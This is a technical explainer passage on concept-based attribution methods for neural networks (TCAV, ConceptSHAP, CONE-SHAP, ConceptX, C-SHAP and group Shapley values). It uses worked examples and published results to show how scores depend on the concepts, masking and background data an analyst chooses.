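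To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an analyst collects pictures of striped objects and random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. At a chosen layer, each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

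The next step measures how the output for "zebra" changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations of picture x, h is the part of the network that turns them into the output for "zebra", and ∇h is the sensitivity of that output to each activation. In a layer with two neurons, sensitivities of 2 and −1 and a stripes vector of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations by 0.01 towards stripes would therefore raise the output by about 0.004. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

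A TCAV score of 0.9 means that slightly more "stripes" would raise the output for 90 percent of the zebra pictures, not that stripes account for 90 percent of the prediction. The score uses only the sign of S, so a concept that always raises the output only slightly scores 1, and several concepts can score 1 at once.

Any set of pictures produces a direction, which may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. A direction that passes this test can still represent something other than its name suggests. When they ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to the direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, possibly because the example pictures for "CEO" included suits and ties.

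### TCAV on brain recordings

TCAV also works on time series. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, applied it to EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Their network labels one-minute recordings as normal or abnormal, and was 85.1 percent accurate on the test set. They tested its last four layers, using 75 examples per concept and averaging the scores over 100 random selections.

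Some concepts came from events that specialists had marked in other recordings. Three kinds of epileptic discharge had significant scores in all four layers, as a neurologist would expect. One of them, spikes and sharp waves, also scored consistently high when the examples came from a different hospital.

Brenner and colleagues also used frequency bands as concepts, which they defined in two ways, by filtering real recordings and by generating sine waves with some added variation. With both methods, only the delta band (1 to 3 hertz) and the theta band (4 to 7 hertz) had significant scores. Theta activity can be a sign of abnormality in a patient who is awake. C-SHAP would have to split each recording into bands and recombine them, whereas TCAV only needs examples of a band.

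But the results depend on the comparison examples. When Brenner and colleagues compared each band with the other bands instead of with random recordings, theta remained significant in every layer, delta did not, and the three faster bands scored highly in some layers.

The negative results are weaker evidence. Eye movements, artefacts and normal background activity had no significant influence in most layers. This suggests that the network does not use them, but these event concepts were also the hardest for the linear classifier to separate from random recordings, probably because most recordings contain them. Their vectors were therefore noisy, and the network may respond to eye movements along a direction that the classifier did not find. Patients' sex also had no significant influence across the layers, but this result is uncertain too because the classifier could barely detect sex.

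### Dividing a network's accuracy

TCAV tests one concept at a time, so every concept in a set can score highly even if the set leaves out much of what the network uses. For time series, a residual concept can cover the rest. ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, instead measures how much of the network's accuracy a set of concepts preserves, then divides that amount among the concepts.

The method cuts the network in two at a chosen layer. The first half produces a list of activations for each part of the input, such as a patch of an image or a few consecutive words. Each concept is a direction in the space of these activations, as in TCAV. Its strength in a part of the input is the inner product of the activations and the direction, and values below a threshold count as zero. A small additional network, g, then reconstructs the activations from the concept strengths alone, and the second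 half of the original network makes a prediction from the reconstruction. The completeness of a set of concepts is

η = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy that any g can achieve, A_network is the accuracy of the original network and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right 90 percent of the time, guessing 50 percent and the reconstruction 80 percent, completeness is 30/40 = 0.75.

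This formula compares accuracies, not individual predictions. If the network and the reconstruction are both right 90 percent of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they can disagree on up to 20 percent of the inputs even though completeness is 1.

A training procedure finds the concepts without anyone labelling them in advance. It searches for directions and a function g that together predict the true labels well. It also rewards directions that closely match a group of similar patches and penalises directions that resemble each other. An analyst then names each direction by looking at the patches that match it best.

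The Shapley values treat the concepts as players and η as the payoff. The formula is the same as for a prediction, so the scores should add up to the completeness of the full set. A score of 0.3 means that the concept accounts for 30% of the network's accuracy above guessing, across the whole dataset. Unlike a C-SHAP score, it does not apply to any particular prediction or show whether the concept raises or lowers the output.

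Yeh and colleagues use the XOR function to show why completeness has to be measured for a whole set of concepts. Suppose two concepts are each present half of the time, independently of each other, and the output is 1 if exactly one of them is present. Knowing about only one concept is no better than guessing, so each concept alone has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1, and each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. With m concepts joined by XOR, any m − 1 of them still have a completeness of 0. Each concept gets a Shapley value of 1/m, because completeness rises from 0 to 1 only when the last concept is added, and each concept is last in 1/m of the possible orders.

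TCAV would probably miss both concepts. The expression a + b − 2ab gives the same results as XOR when a and b are 0 or 1, and its sensitivity to a is 1 − 2b. Among inputs with an output of 1, this sensitivity is +1 for the half that contain only a and −1 for the half that contain only b. The TCAV score is therefore 0.5, which the significance test treats as no effect. A reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper objected that XOR is an extreme case, because a subset of concepts usually gives at least partial information.

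Completeness can also give credit to a concept that the network ignores, if that concept is correlated with one the network uses. Suppose grass and fur always appear together in a set of pictures, and the second half of the network uses only fur. Then g can reconstruct the activations for fur from the strength of grass, so either concept alone has a completeness of 1, and each gets half of the credit. Conditional masking had the same effect in the example of the large and small towns.

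To check whether their method finds the right concepts, Yeh and colleagues created images with up to 15 coloured shapes, of which only five affected the labels. They then showed 20 graduate students ten matching patches for each discovered concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. Each student judged two of five methods, so eight students judged each method. With Yeh and colleagues' method, all eight identified all five relevant shapes. With the other four methods, students identified an average of 2.75 to 3.875 relevant shapes, partly because those methods often found the same shape more than once.

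The study supports the search procedure, but the students judged the concepts, not their Shapley scores. The test was also favourable, because the labels depended on exactly five distinct shapes and the researchers asked each method for five concepts.

### Four concepts in film reviews

The other experiments used real images and text. For a classifier of 50 animal species, the method found 53 concepts after removing near-duplicates. One was a grass texture, which was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Because 53 concepts form about 9 × 10¹⁵ coalitions, Yeh and colleagues estimated the Shapley values with KernelSHAP.

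In Yeh and colleagues' text experiment, a network classifies film reviews as negative (0) or positive (1) with 90 percent accuracy. Four concepts, each matching stretches of ten words, have a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, this means the concept strengths alone give an accuracy of 88.8 percent. Yeh and colleagues also added five stretches of text that match a concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction beforehand was 0.516.

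| Concept | Frequent words | ConceptSHAP score | Average prediction with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, good, character | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The four scores add up to 0.901, although efficiency requires 0.97. The published version of the paper has the same numbers and does not explain the difference. Rounding error is far too small to account for it, and four concepts form only 16 coalitions, so there was no need to sample them. The total would be right if the empty set had a completeness of about 0.07 instead of 0. Alternatively, the scores and the 0.97 may come from separately trained versions of g. The gap of 0.069 is more than twice the difference between the scores of concepts 1 and 2, so their order is uncertain.

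Concept 2 has a higher score than concept 1, but adding text for concept 2 changes the average prediction by 0.152, compared with 0.413 for concept 1. Concept 4 has the lowest score but changes the prediction more than concepts 2 and 3. The reviewers asked whether adding any text at all might have a large effect. In the published version, adding five random sentences moved the average only to 0.498, so the content of the added text matters.

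The two measures can disagree because the added text shows how strongly a concept pushes a prediction when there is a lot of it, while ConceptSHAP depends on how many reviews the network classifies correctly thanks to the concept. Suppose that without any concepts, every review gets a prediction of 0.51 and counts as positive. One concept lowers the prediction to 0.1 but occurs in only 10 percent of the negative reviews. Another lowers it to 0.4 and occurs in a different 20 percent. This other concept has a much weaker effect on each review but corrects twice as many mistakes, so it gets twice the ConceptSHAP score. Yeh and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that concept 2 may help to detect mildly negative reviews.

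### Regions of an image as players

For a single image, the simplest players are its regions, because an analyst can hide a region without knowing the network's activations. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, divide images into small segments and group similar segments from the same class into concepts, such as the wheels or windows of jeeps. In their method, CONE-SHAP, the players are the segments, and the payoff is based on the network's output for the class. A concept's score for the class is the average over its segments, so the method can explain both a single picture and a whole class. The front window was the most important concept in one picture of a jeep, while the body was most important in another where the window was out of sight.

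CONE-SHAP divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values. It therefore assumes that a segment interacts only with segments that touch it or belong to the same concept, and it samples five of these neighbours. All other segments stay visible. This keeps the altered images fairly realistic, but the scores may no longer add up to the prediction.

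Li and colleagues tested the rankings on 20 classes by removing the five most important concepts from the images, or by showing only those five:

| Ranking method | Accuracy without the top five | Accuracy with only the top five |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (TCAV scores for groups of segments) | 17.9% | 48.6% |
| Occlusion (removing one segment at a time) | 8.4% | 61.4% |
| Shapley values from random samples | 5.9% | 63.4% |
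| CONE-SHAP | 4.7% | 67.8% |

A good ranking gives a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. CONE-SHAP did best on both, but simple occlusion achieved most of the improvement over ACE. Shapley values added a few percentage points.

*Explain Any Concept*, by Sun and colleagues, uses larger, more recognisable image regions, such as a dog's head, as players. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects in pictures, produces these regions. The payoff is the classifier's probability for its original prediction when only some of the regions are visible.

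Sun and colleagues run the original network fewer times by training a small surrogate for each image. The surrogate takes a one or a zero for each region as input. A learned layer turns these into the features that the original network would compute just before its final layer, and a copy of that final layer turns the features into class probabilities. The original network processes only the masked images needed to train the surrogate. The surrogate then evaluates the coalitions for the Shapley estimate, for which Sun and colleagues use 50,000 samples.

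The shared final layer should make the surrogate more accurate than a purely linear one. But Sun and colleagues describe the learned part as a simple linear network, which would mean that each region always adds the same amount to the features, whichever other regions are visible. If the original network computes a "guitar" feature only when the strings and the body are both visible, the surrogate can only approximate it.

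The final explanation is the set of regions with the highest total score. Because the total is a plain sum, this set consists of every region with a positive score, however small. The scores are therefore more informative than the masked picture that the user receives. On two large image collections, the method did better than common methods that score pixels or small segments when tested by adding or removing regions in order of importance.

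Kong and colleagues left out the surrogate when they adapted the method to ultrasound images, because they expected it to make the scores less faithful. If two regions cover the same pixels, and those pixels stay visible as long as either region is present, the regions split the credit that one of them would otherwise get. Kong and colleagues therefore also discarded the smaller of any two regions that overlapped by more than 90 percent.

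A method can also combine image regions with internal activations. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) uses the Segment Anything Model to find concepts. To reduce the noise from ordinary masking, it hides regions with a technique designed for convolutional networks. It also adds a measure of completeness, and its experiments include studies with human subjects.

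### Words in a prompt as players

A language model produces a whole text, so there is no single output number to divide. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, create one by comparing the model's response with a target text. Another model turns each text into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. The payoff of a coalition is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

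ConceptX usually takes the model's original response as the target. A word then gets a high score if the response changes a lot without it. The target can also be another text, such as a stereotypical answer, or a single word such as "harmful".

In ConceptX, the players are the words of the prompt that carry meaning, mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. A masked word can be removed, replaced with its antonym or replaced with a neutral substitute generated by GPT-4o mini. For example, in a prompt about the qualities of a leader in a team, "leader" becomes "individual" and "team" becomes "group". These neutral substitutes keep the sentence grammatical, but no word is perfectly neutral, so the score also depends on the choice of substitute.

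ConceptX's scores resemble Shapley values but are calculated differently. For each word, the method takes the average payoff of the sampled coalitions that contain it and subtracts the average payoff of those that do not. If the sample contained every coalition, the result would be the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that gives every coalition the same weight. The Shapley value instead gives every coalition size the same total weight.

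In the first example of the overloaded power line, ConceptX's rule gives the trend and the daily cycle 3/4 each and the residual 1/4, whereas their Shapley values are 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. ConceptX's scores add up to 1.75 instead of 2. ConceptX then rescales them, but the residual would still get 14 percent of the total instead of its Shapley share of 17 percent.

The sampling moves the scores further from Shapley values. ConceptX always includes the coalitions that leave out exactly one word and draws the rest at random, so nearly complete prompts have extra influence. The two averages also come from different coalitions. If "team" happens to appear more often with "leader" than without it, the score for "leader" includes some of the effect of "team".

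Amara and colleagues compared ConceptX with TokenSHAP, which scores every token (a word or part of a word). One test used 240 prompts that combine a neutral request with the statement that the user is a woman or a man. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases for all three language models tested, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than 10 percent.

Part of this lead comes from the smaller number of players. The prompt "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO" has eight words, of which at most four carry meaning. Random scores would put "woman" in the top two a quarter of the time if all eight words were scored, but at least half the time if only the meaningful ones were. The study's random baseline scores all tokens, so it does not correct for this.

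The variant that used "woman" or "man" as its target ranked the gender word first almost twice as often as the variant that used the original response. But a response can be closer in meaning to "woman" simply because it mentions women, even if it contains no stereotype.

In two further tests, Amara and colleagues removed the highest-scoring word from each prompt or sentence. For film reviews, they used a separate classifier to measure how much the sentiment changed. For 1,113 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, they measured how often the attack still succeeded. With the prompts unchanged, 46.3 percent of the attacks succeeded.

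| How the word was chosen | Change in sentiment, Gemma-3-4B | Change in sentiment, Mistral-7B | Successful attacks, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX with removal | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| ConceptX with neutral words | 0.252 | 0.253 | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o mini picks the word | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

ConceptX found more effective words than TokenSHAP for Mistral, but not for Gemma. Amara and colleagues attribute this to words such as "not" and "without", which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence but are not among ConceptX's players. Asking GPT-4o mini for the most important word worked best in every column. This is a useful way to choose a word to change, though GPT-4o mini does not test how the explained model responds to different prompts.

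The attack results also don't measure how useful the responses were. Removing the key word can make a response safe because the prompt no longer conveys the request. Adding a short reminder to behave responsibly, which leaves the original request intact, reduced the attack success rate to 22.3 percent.

### How the methods compare

ConceptX works with a commercial language model that only returns text, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP require access to the network's internal activations.

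| Method | Players | Masking | Payoff | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP | Components of a series, such as its trend | Components from background samples | Average model output | Model outputs, background data |
| TCAV | None (tests one direction at a time) | None | None (counts positive sensitivities) | Activations, gradients |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions in a layer's activations | Leaves the concept out of the reconstruction | Share of the accuracy above guessing | Activations, later layers, labelled data |
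| CONE-SHAP | Small image segments | Hides the segment | Output for one class | Model outputs, activations |
| *Explain Any Concept* | Objects and their parts | Hides the region | Probability of the predicted class | Model outputs, final layer |
| ConceptX | Meaningful words in a prompt | Removal, neutral word or antonym | Similarity of the response to a target | Text responses |

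## How much does the explanation depend on which concepts are chosen?

A model's prediction for a single series can have several different explanations, because the analyst decides what counts as a concept. In the power line example, the trend (3 megawatts), the daily cycle (2) and the residual (1) scored 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3, which add up to the 2-megawatt overload. Another analyst might see no reason to separate the cycle from the residual and might merge them into one concept called "fluctuations".

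The fluctuations come to 3 megawatts. Neither the fluctuations nor the trend overloads the line alone, but together they exceed its limit by 2 megawatts, so each gets a score of 1. The trend's score has risen from 5/6 to 1, although the trend has not changed. The fluctuations' score is less than the scores of their two parts, which added up to 7/6.

The difference comes from the second megawatt of overload, which appears only when all three concepts are present. The first requires only the trend and the daily cycle. The Shapley value divides each megawatt equally among the concepts it requires. With three concepts, the trend gets half of the first megawatt and a third of the second. After the merger, only two concepts share the second megawatt, so the trend gets half of that too.

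Splitting a concept can therefore increase its total credit. If an analyst split the fluctuations into ten parts, and some surplus required the trend and all ten parts, the parts would together receive 10/11 of that surplus and the trend 1/11. An analyst who uses one trend but separate daily, weekly and yearly cycles may give seasonality more credit than one who uses a single seasonal concept.

Merging concepts can also increase their combined credit. Suppose another model outputs 1 (an alarm) when demand reaches 3 megawatts and 0 otherwise. The trend alone triggers the alarm, and so do the cycle and the residual together. With three concepts, the trend scores 2/3, and the cycle and the residual score 1/6 each, for a total of 1/3. If the analyst merges the cycle and the residual, the merged concept scores 1/2 and so does the trend.

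Splitting a concept can change the ranking even when the total score stays the same. A concept with a score of 3 ranks above one with a score of 2, but if the analyst splits it into two concepts that score 1.5 each, both rank below the other.

### When do the parts add up to the whole?

*groupShapley*, by Jullum and colleagues, compares scoring a group of features as one player with scoring its members separately and adding up the results. They prove that the two methods agree if the groups are statistically independent and the model is additive across groups, meaning that its output is a sum of functions that each use only one group. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues say that real applications rarely meet them.

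Their proof is for conditional masking, where a feature that is present carries information about correlated features in other groups. C-SHAP uses interventional masking, for which additivity alone is enough. If the model is additive, a concept's contribution depends only on which members of its own group are present, so the other groups can't affect the total. A linear model whose input is the sum of the components is additive, but the overload model is not, because the effect of each component depends on how close the others bring the line to its limit.

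Under interventional masking, interactions between only two concepts don't change the totals, because each side gets half of the surplus whether it is added alone or as part of a group. The totals can differ only if some surplus depends on three or more concepts, as the second megawatt of overload does.

Jullum and colleagues' simulations with ten features mostly fit this. When they added products of features from different groups to a linear model, the two ways of scoring still agreed as long as the features were independent. The scores disagreed when the features were correlated, and the gap was larger with three big groups than with five small ones. The exception is a nonlinear model in which each interaction also involved only two features. Jullum and colleagues report a large gap for this model even with independent features, although by the Shapley formula there should be none. The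 gap may come from errors in their payoff estimates, which they based on 1,000 random draws.

Some methods guarantee that the parts add up. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, show that Owen values, which GRAIL also uses, have this property, and so does the two-step Shapley value. The two-step value first scores the groups as players. Each member of a group then gets its Shapley value from a game played inside the group alone, plus an equal share of whatever is left of the group's score. For the power line, with the cycle and the residual as a group, the methods give:

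| Method | Trend | Daily cycle | Residual | Cycle and residual together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, three concepts | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| Shapley value, two concepts | 1 | | | 1 |
| Owen value | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Two-step Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With Owen or two-step values, the scores of a group's parts add up to the group's score. But the analyst still has to choose the groups. If the trend and the cycle are grouped instead, their Owen values are 3/4 each and the residual's is 1/2, twice its previous value.

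Miroshnikov and colleagues propose using the data to choose the groups, by putting together features that carry a lot of information about each other. In a simulation with seven variables, this method recovered the three groups they had built in, whereas grouping by ordinary correlation missed most of the links because they were not linear. If the groups are independent of one another, interventional and conditional masking also give the same group scores. In the example of the large and small towns, the two kinds of masking divided a score of 1 differently between the trend and the daily cycle, but both give 1 to a merged concept, perhaps called "size of town".

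Features can also be grouped by how they interact in the model. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, test which features interact, merge those that do and give each group a single score. They illustrate their concern about scoring features separately with a model that returns X₁ + X₃. The data also contain X₂, an exact copy of X₃ that the model ignores. Suppose each variable averages zero and equals 1 for the prediction being explained, and X₁ is independent of the other two. With conditional masking, X₁ scores 1 while X₂ and X₃ score 1/2 each. If the analyst leaves out the unused copy, X₃ scores 1, the same as X₁. (Sivill and Flach write that the two copies would each score higher than X₁, but the formula gives them lower scores.) Interventional masking avoids this particular problem because it gives the unused copy a score of zero.

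For the power line, Sivill and Flach's method would merge all three concepts into one group with a score of 2, because they all interact. That is correct, but it only repeats the prediction.

### Where does the trend end and the level begin?

Merging and splitting leave the components unchanged, but an analyst can also move part of the series from one concept to another while keeping both names. Suppose a series rises in a straight line from 10 to 12, and the model returns its last value. The trend is a line that rises by 2, and the bias is the constant that remains after subtracting the trend.

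If the analyst measures time from the start of the series, the trend runs from 0 to 2, the bias is 10, and the trend contributes 2 at the last point. If the analyst measures time from the middle, the trend runs from −1 to 1, the bias is 11, and the trend contributes 1 at the last point. Measuring from the end makes the trend run from −2 to 0, so it contributes nothing at the last point. All three versions add up to the same series.

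The scores also depend on the background. If the background series is flat at 10, its trend is 0 and its bias is 10, and there are 2 units to divide:

| Time is zero at | Trend at the last point | Bias | Trend score | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| The middle | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| The end | 0 | 12 | 0 | 2 |

So the trend explains all of the difference, half of it or none of it, depending on where the analyst starts counting.

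The rules in C-SHAP do not specify where the trend line crosses zero, so either version could apply. Jutte and colleagues describe bias as the average level, which implies measuring time from the middle of the series. But it is common to number time steps from zero, and a programmer who multiplies the slope by those numbers measures time from the start.

This matters for the aircraft engine result, where the trend had the highest average score. If a network relies on the most recent pressure readings, the trend would get about twice as much credit with time measured from the start as with time measured from the middle. If the network responds only to the slope, the trend would get the same credit either way, because moving the zero point only shifts a constant between trend and bias, and a constant does not affect the slope. Calculating the scores with both conventions would help tell the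 two networks apart without any new training.

### One activity window, two explanations

Jutte and colleagues give a real example of how much the decomposition matters. They took one network trained on raw windows and explained its prediction for a single three-second window from the activity data twice.

With the decomposition for lay users, scale had the most influence, followed by trend and bias. High frequency and variance mattered little. Jutte and colleagues conclude that the network responded to how large the fluctuations were, not to their shape or to how their strength changed within the window. With the wavelet decomposition, the approximation, which contains the level and all slow movements, had the most influence. The component that captures the fast oscillation scored fairly low.

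Someone who saw only the wavelet chart would probably conclude that the network relies on the signal's level and largely ignores rapid movement, while someone who saw only the other chart would conclude that the strength of the movement matters most. Yet both sets of scores add up to the same total, because both decompositions rebuild the window exactly and Jutte and colleagues used the same background samples for both.

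Their explanation is that the wavelet components add up, so the height of the largest fluctuation is spread over several of them, whereas scale captures it in one number. Masking the scale strengthens or weakens every fluctuation in the window at once, both slow and fast. No wavelet component or combination of them does that, because each component also determines the shape of the signal. Adding up wavelet scores therefore cannot recover the score for scale, although in an additive model the score for a merged concept could be recovered this way.

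Jutte and colleagues chose this single window to illustrate the two decompositions. They don't report how often the explanations point in different directions, or whether the difference remains after averaging over the whole test set. Their global results use only the decomposition for lay users.

### Order, thresholds and window sizes

Readers can tell from a chart's labels whether an explanation uses wavelets or readable concepts, but they can't see the settings used in the decomposition. Jutte and colleagues warn that the order of extraction may significantly affect the explanations. They leave measuring its effects, and those of the filtering threshold, wavelet type and window size, to future research.

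The order in which concepts are extracted can change their values. For the series 1, 4, 3, 6, removing the trend first leaves fluctuations with a scale of 1.2. If the analyst extracts the bias and the scale before the trend, the scale is 2.5, because the steady rise now counts as part of the fluctuation. "Scale" then partly measures the trend, so it could receive a high score when the model responds to rising series.

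Window sizes can matter just as much. Jutte and Odyurt separate low from high frequency with a 75-point moving average, which keeps 64 percent of a wave that repeats every 150 points. If a linear model responds only to that wave, and the two frequency concepts add up to the series, low frequency gets 64 percent of the credit. It would get about 95 percent with a 25-point average and nothing with a 150-point average.

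The same label can also mean different things in different studies. In the computer study, high frequency is what remains after removing the moving average. In the activity study, it is what remains after a wavelet filter, divided by the local strength of the signal. Comparing the two high-frequency scores therefore would not show which network relies more on rapid changes.

Researchers have begun to test such choices for methods that use segments of a series as players. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using four classifiers and two measures of explanation quality. A study of decompositions could use the same design, but it would need a quality measure that does not require scores for single time points.

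### What happens when age becomes an age band?

There is more evidence for tabular data, where each row describes a person and each column a feature such as age or occupation. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands, a routine step in data preparation. Ages in the same band become identical, so the explanation can no longer attribute any of the prediction to differences between them.

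In one case from US census data, Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the person fixed and divided age into 12 bands of equal width, each represented by the median age of the people in it. The score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth most important.

They also ran larger experiments in which they trained a new model for each way of dividing age. For some people, age's importance rank changed by as many as 20 places. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. These changes may reflect both the new division of age and real differences in how the new models used it. The same two effects are mixed in a concept-informed model, because it must be retrained for each new decomposition.

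A change of 20 places is surprising in a dataset with only eight features. It probably happened because Hwang and colleagues turned every category, such as each type of occupation, into a separate yes-or-no feature. This creates many features with small scores, so a modest change in age's score can move it past many of them.

Some of the change in an explanation can also be random, because KernelSHAP samples coalitions. Patel (2026) measured this noise separately in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. He trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then kept it fixed. He divided age into three, five or ten bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people using the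 original ages and each of the six banded versions, with both KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of the input.

Patel measured the noise by rerunning each method on the original ages with different random seeds. Changes due to the age bands count as distinguishable from noise only if they are larger than the changes from rerunning the method.

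| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Versions where the change in the age score exceeded the noise | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Size of the change relative to the noise | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |
| Lowest median rank correlation with the original explanation | 0.979 | 0.986 |

For KernelSHAP, the effect is therefore clearly not just sampling noise, but it was small in absolute terms. The median change was 2.2 percentage points of predicted probability, 59 times as large as the noise, which was less than 0.04 points. The order of the features hardly changed, and the three most important ones typically stayed the same.

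Patel's results may differ from those of Hwang and colleagues because the studies were set up and reported differently. Patel gave each categorical feature a single score, so there were only 12 players and fewer small scores for age to overtake. He also reports typical changes, whereas the drop from first to fifth and the shift of 20 places describe particular people. In a smaller test with 60 people, Patel trained a second forest on age bands, and the typical change was about twice as large as with the unchanged forest. This suggests that retraining accounts for part of the larger shifts that Hwang and colleagues found.

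LIME's smaller response does not make it more reliable. Its scores varied more when Patel repeated the calculation, which makes a real effect harder to detect. SHAP scores must also add up to the prediction, so they have to change when it does, but LIME's scores don't have to.

Grouping ages into bands changed the forest's input as well as the explanation, although the forest itself stayed the same. With three bands of equal width, the forest received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41. Patel shows that for KernelSHAP this is exactly equivalent to explaining a person aged 29.2 against a background of people with banded ages. Some of the change in the scores is therefore a correct response to a different input. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8 percent of people, but the age score often changed noticeably even when the class did not.

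C-SHAP would allow a cleaner test because a concept-agnostic model still receives the original series when all the concepts are present, whichever decomposition the analyst uses. A new decomposition therefore leaves the prediction and the total to be divided among the concepts unchanged, so any change in the scores comes from the new concepts and the hybrids they create. Repeating the calculation with other background samples would measure the noise.

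### A choice of question

A defender of concept scores can reply that none of this is a fault, because choosing concepts means choosing a question, and different questions have different answers. For the series that rises from 10 to 12, one analyst asks how much the rise since the start added to the last value. Another asks how much the rise added if the average level stays fixed. The correct answers are 2 and 1, respectively. Jutte and colleagues take a similar view when they recommend choosing the decomposition to suit the application and its users.

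The dependence on chosen concepts is less of a problem when the reader knows which question the analyst asked and cares about the answer. It is more of a problem when the concepts depend on a filtering threshold or window width. An engineer who wants to know whether rapid vibration matters has no opinion on whether a moving average should cover 25 points or 75. If the score depends heavily on that width, the engineer gets an answer to a question they never asked. The same problem arises when "trend" refers to different quantities in two charts.

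A user of concept scores should therefore publish the rule for each concept along with the chart, including the order of extraction, the thresholds, the window sizes and the point where the trend is zero. Patel similarly recommends, for tables, that a record of how an explanation was made should include the data preparation. The record should also include the background samples and the masking rule, because they also determine what the scores compare.

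A reader cannot judge from the rule alone how much it affects the explanation. Jullum and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. A C-SHAP user could similarly report the range of each score over a few reasonable settings, next to the range from redrawing the background samples. If trend ranks first in every version, the reader can worry less about the exact settings. The user should also disclose whether they chose the concepts before or after seeing the scores, and which alternatives they tried, since someone who tries ten decompositions can probably find one that supports the conclusion they expected.

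A useful caption for the rising series could be short: "The trend adds 1 to the prediction, compared with a flat series at 10. Trend means the best-fitting straight line, set to zero in the middle of the window. If the line is instead set to zero at the start of the window, the trend adds 2."

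## Does a high score show that the model relies on the concept?

A caption such as "the trend adds 1 to the prediction" describes the result of an experiment on the model. The analyst replaces the trend of a background sample with the trend of the series being explained and records how much the output changes. Each of the other concepts comes from either the series or the background sample. The score is the average change over all the background samples and all the orders in which the concepts could be swapped in.

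A concept scores zero if such a swap never changes the output, so a nonzero score proves that at least one swap did. Correlations in the data can't prove this, because a model can ignore a quantity that correlates with its predictions. But the swaps may have changed the output only for hybrid series. The flawed model for large and small towns ignored the daily cycle for every real series, yet the cycle scored −2.

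People who see a high score for trend often want to go further and conclude that the network measures the trend internally, that low-scoring concepts don't matter, that the trend causes the outcome, or that a different trend would have changed the decision.

### Inside the model

C-SHAP changes inputs and records outputs, so it cannot distinguish between two models that reach the same outputs in different ways. Suppose one model fits a straight line to five points and returns the line's value at the last point, while another returns the last point itself. For the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, both return 10. If the background is a flat series at 5 and the trend is zero in the middle of the window, the hybrids are straight lines too, so the models agree on every coalition. C-SHAP therefore gives the trend a score of 4 and the bias a score of 1 for both models, although only the first measures a trend.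 The high score for growth in the electricity experiment has the same ambiguity.

The two models give different outputs when the input is not a straight line. If the last point rises from 10 to 15, the model that fits a line returns 13 and the other returns 15.

Examining a network's activations can also mislead. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, the source of C-SHAP's definition of a concept, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, so changing a bar's colour did not change the prediction. But TCAV, which looks for concepts in the activations, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Most green bars were vertical, so the direction TCAV found for "green"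 probably also pointed towards "vertical".

### Scores of zero

A concept can score zero even when the output depends on it. Suppose a model returns 1 (an alarm) when demand is more than 1 megawatt above or below normal, and 0 otherwise. The trend adds 2 megawatts, the daily cycle subtracts 2, and both background values are 0.

| Concepts present | Deviation from normal | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
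| Trend | +2 | 1 |
| Daily cycle | −2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Adding the trend changes the payoff by +1 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, so its score is zero. The same is true of the daily cycle, yet removing either one would set off the alarm.

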